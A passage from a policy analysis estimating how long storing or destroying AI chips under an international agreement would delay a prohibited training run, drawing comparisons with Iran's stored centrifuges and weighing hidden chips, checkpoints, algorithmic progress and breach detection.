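| Stored racks and power equipment | A week to 3 months | 2–4 | 1–7 | How easily the heavy units move |
| Stored racks, new power equipment | 10–33 | 2–4, during the wait | 10–33 | Suppliers' queues |
| New chips, bought on the open market | 3 | Up to 4 | 3–7 | Access to suppliers |
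| New chips, Huawei's late-2025 output only | 3 | 2–9 | 4–12 | Share of output the owner can claim |

Only one row shows a delay of ten months or more at both ends of its range, and that delay applies only if the owner has to buy power equipment through the normal queue. An owner that could rent generators or take them from another site would avoid much of the wait.

The delay from destroying chips depends heavily on the size of the cluster. In its introduction to its data centre database, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in two years could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if current trends continue. Huawei would need nearly five years at its late-2025 rate to replace that much capacity, whereas Nvidia would need less than three months. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so the delay from destroying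 a cluster of a given size shrinks each year for anyone who can still buy chips.

An agreement could prevent this by also halting chip production, so that the owner could not replace destroyed chips at all while the halt lasted. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider such a halt feasible because only a handful of factories make the necessary parts.

### What shortens the delay

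Undeclared chips have the same effect as chips the owner never removed. If the owner of the hypothetical cluster had 25,000 hidden chips, it would need only 75,000 from the store, and the delay would fall from 2–4 months to 1.1–3 months. With 100,000 hidden chips, there would be no delay.

Hiding that many chips is conceivable. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's about 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Even the low figure is nearly three times what the hypothetical run needs. But smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, so a government would have to find and collect them before it could use them together.

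Such a run would also be possible under more optimistic estimates, which come from discussions of Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 300,000 of the 20 million unaccounted for. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, or about 100,000 chips from today's stock.

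Rented chips can also replace stored ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are available for commercial rent. The hypothetical run would need about 1 percent of that rentable supply. Renting is normal in the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

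A government can close this route more easily than it can find hidden chips, because the cloud company knows its customers and can cut them off, but the agreement would have to require this. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found only one that would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

Preparation may shorten the delay more than either. Iran had already begun preparing the pilot plant when it gave notice in September 2019. An AI developer could test its training code on a smaller permitted cluster, train installation crews and keep spare cables at the hall. It could also order transformers years in advance, perhaps as spares for a permitted site, which would cut the longest delay in the table to a few months. The agreement would have to limit spare equipment, or at least make the owner declare it, to preserve the longer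 delay.

### What lengthens it

Damage spread evenly across the stored chips would add only days or weeks to the delay. If 5 percent of the chips failed, the remaining 95,000 would finish the hypothetical run about five days later. If a fifth failed, the run would finish about three weeks later. Damage to the network could cause a longer delay, since a few faulty switches can idle many working chips.

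Distance within a country also adds little delay. In the transformer trial, an 800-mile move, including unloading and connection, took less than a week. Transporting racks by truck would delay the first delivery by a few days, and the rate of deliveries after that would depend on how many trucks and crews the owner had.

Who controls the store matters more. Under Plan A, new American data centres would be in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. If stored chips were placed the same way, their owner would have to seize them before reinstalling them. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also proposes that each side keep an agreed stock of chips in "cold storage", to return to if the deal breaks down. The owners could count on getting those chips back, much as Iran expected to get its IR-2ms back after ten years.

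Losing skilled staff would slow the whole job. If the owner could assemble only half the crews it needed, it would reinstall 12,500 chips a month, and the delay would roughly double, to between four and eight months. Finding faults in the rebuilt cluster could add further weeks or months.

### Detecting a breach and responding in time

Other governments have to detect the breach, decide what to do, and act before the training run ends. In the hypothetical case, they have five to seven months, counting reinstallation and training, compared with three months if the cluster had stayed in place.

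The extra time changes the outcome only if the response takes longer than three months but less than five to seven months. For example, it doesn't help a government that can already stop the run within two months, or one that needs a year and would be too late even with the delay.

In Iran's case, deciding to respond was by far the slowest step. Inspectors could confirm a breach within a day, and the UN sanctions returned 30 days after the European governments invoked snapback, but those governments had waited more than four years to invoke it. If governments took three months to decide on a response to the hypothetical breach and another month to carry it out, they would have enough time only if the cluster had been dismantled. This assumes their response would stop the run, whereas the sanctions did not stop Iran's nuclear program.

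Detection takes longer if the owner uses a hidden site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that inspectors would find large data centres within days or weeks. It describes sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find, sites with 10,000 as probably fairly easy, and sites with 1,000 as uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. If training works across several sites, an owner could split 100,000 chips among a dozen smaller buildings and keep each one below that limit.

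A monitored store helps here because inspectors can see the chips leave, wherever they are going. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips for a similar reason, arguing that rogue data centres would be difficult to detect. Inspectors might miss a forbidden run on an installed cluster for weeks, but they would be very unlikely to miss the removal of nearly 1,400 racks from a sealed building. Some governments may value this early warning by itself. An article in War on the Rocks argued that Washington and Beijing could agree to limited monitoring to give each other such warning, even while both continued to develop AI.

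The time available to respond to a breach can also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that have both stopped advancing while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart before the follower catches up. In the paper's example, catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Detecting the breach after ten months would therefore be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

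Gan also calculates a minimum for this window. Below 6.9 months, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs what the countries gain from the agreement. In his example, the window shrinks to that length after about 19 months of pause. If dismantling added two months to the 5.7, the window would be 7.7 months, which is above the minimum again. This is only a rough indication, because Gan does not model dismantling and his inputs are illustrative. His follower also initially gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas, which it might be able to use with few chips.

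Delays of weeks or months matter most if AI progress would be very fast once the chips were running. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that computing power would keep growing under Plan A while the agreement held software back. It calculates that if the agreement broke down in 2033, a burst of AI-driven progress that would otherwise have taken a year could take about two weeks. Even a few days of detection or deliberation could then be too long.

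With the same 100,000 chips in storage, a two-week run would take two months if it used chips as they arrived, and four and a half months if it waited for all of them. A government that needed six weeks to respond could stop the run in time only if the chips had been in storage. But if the prohibited work would take two years anyway, another two to four months would rarely affect whether a government could stop it.

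Forethought doubts that governments would act even if they had the time. Destroying data centres would immediately harm their own economies, and a country whose rival had already pulled ahead might prefer to race.

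## Where AI chips differ from centrifuges

Applying a formula for centrifuges to AI chips makes sense only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the result. Many writers on AI think the two are alike enough for a useful comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, because each needs a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate.

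Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. They argue that AI is useful in almost every industry and that none of its inputs is as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. They add that AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They would rather model AI governance on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Hatz answers critics of this kind by arguing that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

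Horowitz and Kahn argue about how to govern AI in general. The narrower question of whether storing chips would delay their owner depends mainly on who can make new chips, what happens to work already done, how fast algorithms improve and what the chips could otherwise be used for.

### Who can make replacements

Iran made its own centrifuges. By its later years, it could have replaced the advanced machines it had stored within months.

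No country makes the most advanced AI chips by itself. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories make all the logic dies, the parts of AI chips that do the computing, though he calls this speculative. Miles Brundage (2025), in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks inspectors could track chipmaking much more easily than nuclear technology, because chipmaking depends on these two companies while nine countries have nuclear weapons.

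The choice between storing and destroying therefore matters more for chips than it did for Iran's centrifuges. Refilling a hall with stored racks would delay the hypothetical training run by one to four months. If governments instead decommissioned both the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it had lost. That estimate comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development.

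Horowitz and Kahn object that the concentration of chipmaking is temporary. Export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to catch up, smugglers already get around the controls, and somewhat less advanced chips are good enough for many purposes. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, is more optimistic about the supply chain. He describes chipmaking as among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

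Both could be right over different periods. China already makes AI chips in quantity, though far fewer than Nvidia sells, so it is between Iran, which could replace its machines, and a country that has to import every chip. Its ability to replace chips will probably improve. Concentrated supply could make destroying chips effective under an agreement lasting a few years, but it is a weak basis for one that might last decades, like MIRI's.

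It also means that destroying the same number of chips would hurt some countries more than others. In 2025, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion. A country that can buy replacements would lose that money and a few months, while one that cannot might lose the capability for years. The second country would have good reason to refuse equal terms, or to insist on storing the chips instead. Hatz cites the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, which looked to the Soviets like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

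### Work already done

Iran also had the enriched uranium its centrifuges had produced. A country can ship this heavy material abroad or dilute it with natural uranium, and inspectors can weigh what remains.

An AI training run produces a file of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading models with public weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many intermediate copies, called checkpoints, during training. Barnett says that verifiably deleting weights is an unsolved problem. He argues that tamper-proof logs would not solve it, because developers might extract the weights from their own hardware by measuring physical signals it gives off.

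An owner with a checkpoint can resume training where it stopped. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical cluster had finished two thirds of its run before putting the chips into storage. If it later reinstalled 25,000 chips a month and used them as they arrived, it would finish the run in 2.8 months, compared with five if it had to start again. If it had finished 90 percent of the run, it would need about a month and a half. Uranium enriched to 20 percent has had roughly that same share of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

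Inspectors can also lose the ability to verify uranium, as they have with Iran's highly enriched stock since June 2025. But Iran cannot copy that uranium, and each bomb would use some of it up. An AI developer can hand over a model's weights, keep a copy, and run the model as often as it likes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, recommends strong security to stop model weights from leaving a data centre. This would help protect future models, but it cannot show that nobody copied the weights before the security was in place. Anyone estimating the delay from dismantling a cluster should therefore assume that the owner still has its latest checkpoint.

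Training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few chips are enough to run it. Dismantling large clusters therefore does little to stop anyone from using a dangerous model that already exists, just as removing centrifuges does nothing about a finished bomb. This is Barnett's main reason for wanting limits before such models exist. Daley (2026) similarly argues in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden run after its owner has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

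### Algorithms that need fewer chips

The amount of enrichment needed for a bomb has not changed since 2015, but the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling because developers find better algorithms and training data. Stored chips could therefore support more capable AI when they are reinstalled than when they were removed.

Estimates of the speed vary enormously:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets the lowest figure, a fall of about 1.6 times a year, by holding the amount of data and the size of the model fixed.
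- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, sets three estimates of roughly three to four times a year side by side. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls five to ten times a year. About three times a year is left after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less training. The reductions range from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about ten. Its authors consider the method quite unreliable.
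- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest overall rate, at which the computing needed halves every two months. It measures how cheaply developers match a level that somebody has already reached, so it may overstate how fast a project could reach a new one.

The table applies four of these rates to the hypothetical run, which needs 100,000 chips for three months. It shows how many chips would do the same job in the same time after one, two or three years.

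| Yearly fall in computing needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 62,500 | 39,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | Fewer than one |

Even if the compute needed for a run fell only threefold each year, the owner would need less than 4 percent of its stored chips after three years. Hiding 3,700 chips would be easier than hiding 100,000, and the owner might never have to open the store. If it did open the store after one year, it could reinstall the chips and finish the run in 2.8 months, saving as much time as it would by resuming from a checkpoint two thirds of the way through.

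These rates come from years when developers were using more and more computing, and they might not continue under an agreement that stopped this growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, algorithmic progress depends more on computing than on the passage of time, and freezing computing would slow it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

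The bottom rows of the table are therefore poor forecasts for a world in which large training runs have stopped. But the top row is not a safe forecast either, because a single discovery can have a large effect. MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers could make such a discovery during a pause, and unlike a centrifuge, it could not be put into storage.

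For this reason the draft agreement restricts research as well as chips. It would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, because a cluster that size would need two years to reach the draft's limit for a training run, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same cluster could match that result in 27 days. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher calls verification of a research ban one of the plan's weak points, although Scher counts only 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, few enough for inspectors to interview. Verification would be much harder if AI systems did the research.

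Iran left most of its stored IR-1s in Hall B because it had built better centrifuges. Stored AI chips would likewise become less important if factories kept producing stronger ones. But if an agreement also stopped production, the stored chips would remain among the best available, and better algorithms would let their owner do more with them.

### The cost of leaving chips idle

Iran's stored centrifuges had little civilian value. The country's nuclear power plant at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium, so storing 13,000 machines did not reduce its electricity supply. AI chips, by contrast, earn money every day they run. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also reported that demand for AI chips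 still exceeded supply.

Scher compares AI with CFCs, the gases that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time, and he guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times as large. The ratio is very rough, but it makes the Montreal Protocol, which people often cite as a precedent, look much less encouraging.

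An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says that AI models and nuclear explosions both require scarce physical inputs, but that they have no other important similarities. AI lacks the sharp line between civil and military programmes that nuclear technology has. A government can check that uranium goes only to power stations without watching anyone who uses the electricity. But the same AI chips can serve a hospital and a forbidden training run on the same day, so inspectors have to learn something about what the chips are doing. Daley warns that inspectors could also learn how a laboratory organises its most valuable processes, which gives the laboratory's government a reason to restrict their access.

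The high civilian value of AI chips makes storing them more expensive and less stable than storing centrifuges. Iran's government gave up capacity in return for sanctions relief, and began to restore it when the relief disappeared. Owners of AI chips would have an incentive to take them out of storage from the first day, even if every promise to them were kept, and many owners are companies with money to spend on lobbying. Barnett expects resistance to grow as people and businesses come to depend on AI. Destroying the chips would remove this temptation, but owners would fight destruction much harder than storage.

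Owners could keep the chips running on permitted work, such as serving existing models to customers, while inspectors checked that nobody used them for a large training run. This would preserve most of the chips' value, but also the ability to do such a run. Because the cluster would still be installed, powered and connected, its owners could start one without spending any time on reinstallation.

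### Competing proposals for a safe margin

MIRI's draft agreement makes that trade-off. Within 120 days, countries would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a site they had declared to an international body. Large data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running older models. If even that became unsafe, operators would switch the chips off and inspectors would confirm it. Knowing where the chips are would also make it easier for other governments to disable them if a country kept breaking the rules. The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* refers to destroying the chips instead.

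Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, and no country may destroy chips without oversight. Without these rules, an owner could report chips as scrapped and hide them.

The proposal acknowledges the concern that keeping chips in existence makes breakout time "too short", but relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for it. The record of nuclear inspections supports the reliance on verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems that countries had widely adopted, although weaker earlier ones had missed secret sites. He expected the main problems of verifying chips to be manageable too, but only after substantial preparation, including developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets.

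A 2026 proposal for an "AI breakout time" borrows more directly from the Iran deal. It would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI, such as systems that can improve themselves without human help or enable biological attacks. The margin is wide because forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain that a planned three years might turn out to be one. Regulators could adjust both the permitted models and the number of chips, allowing fewer chips if the models were stronger. They would tighten the limits if a more efficient training method leaked.

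The proposal estimates that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace. A margin of two to three years would therefore require undoing some existing progress, and the proposal recommends destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

Deleting those weights would probably gain less time than the proposal needs. Nobody could verify that every copy was gone, and even if every copy were, developers could start again from the best models with public weights, which are only months behind. Limits on chips would have to provide most of the time, but storing racks adds one to four months. To reach two or three years, governments would probably have to destroy chips and stop production of new ones, or keep permitted AI far below the dangerous level.

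Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, doubts that anyone can yet say how long AI breakout would take. The most dangerous activities might need months or more, but he thinks some specific, important change could take "hours, minutes, or even seconds". For example, he says inspectors might miss a company switching off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated AI research. An owner could do this on a running cluster without taking any chips out of storage, so dismantling clusters delays only the kinds of breakout that need a lot of computing.

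Brundage also argues that inspection does not settle how to respond to a breach. He was writing in June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran. By his account, almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings, yet the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the inspectors' work did not prevent the war. He supports a similar agency for AI, but mainly to enforce basic safety standards that most countries already want.

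Horowitz and Kahn's point about gradual value also complicates all these plans. Iran's breakout time had a clear end point: enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody knows how much training produces a gravely dangerous model, so the MIRI authors use a fixed amount of computing as a stand-in. It is fairly easy to calculate how long dismantling a cluster would delay a training run of known size, but much less certain whether that run would produce such a model.

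### A few months at the current pace

Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. To show how much can change in a few months, the table combines Anthropic's growth with three of the rates of algorithmic progress above. It gives the factor by which a developer growing at that pace would increase its effective computing, meaning computing adjusted for better algorithms, over each period.

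| Yearly fall in computing needed | After one month | After four months | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 3 times | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 3.4 | 22 |

These figures are only a guide, because spending covers serving customers as well as training, and a dollar buys more computing each year. At the middle rate, a four-month delay sets a developer back by a little more than a doubling. A ten-month delay, the shortest if the developer has to buy new power equipment through the normal queue, sets it back by slightly more than the estimated gain from inventing the transformer.

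The effect of that loss depends on what other countries do. If one country breaks an agreement while its rivals keep to it, the rivals make no progress and the table does not apply to them. The delay then matters because it gives other governments time to respond. If the agreement collapses and every country reinstalls its chips, an equal delay leaves their relative positions unchanged. But a country that needed four months while its rival needed two would fall behind by two months of progress, or a factor of about 1.5 at the middle rate.

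The loss is most serious for a country that dismantles its clusters while others outside the agreement carry on. MIRI researchers estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A four-month delay would use up two thirds of that lead, or more if the lead has since shrunk. Governments are therefore unlikely to dismantle clusters unless their main rivals do so at the same time.

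The owner of a dismantled cluster may also be able to improve its algorithms while it reinstalls the chips. Barnett warns that models capable of automating AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, which takes far fewer chips than training. If an owner with such a model made its algorithms more efficient at a rate of tenfold a year, a training run would need less than half the original computing by the end of a four-month reinstallation. Iran had no way to halve the enrichment needed for a bomb while it was reinstalling its centrifuges.
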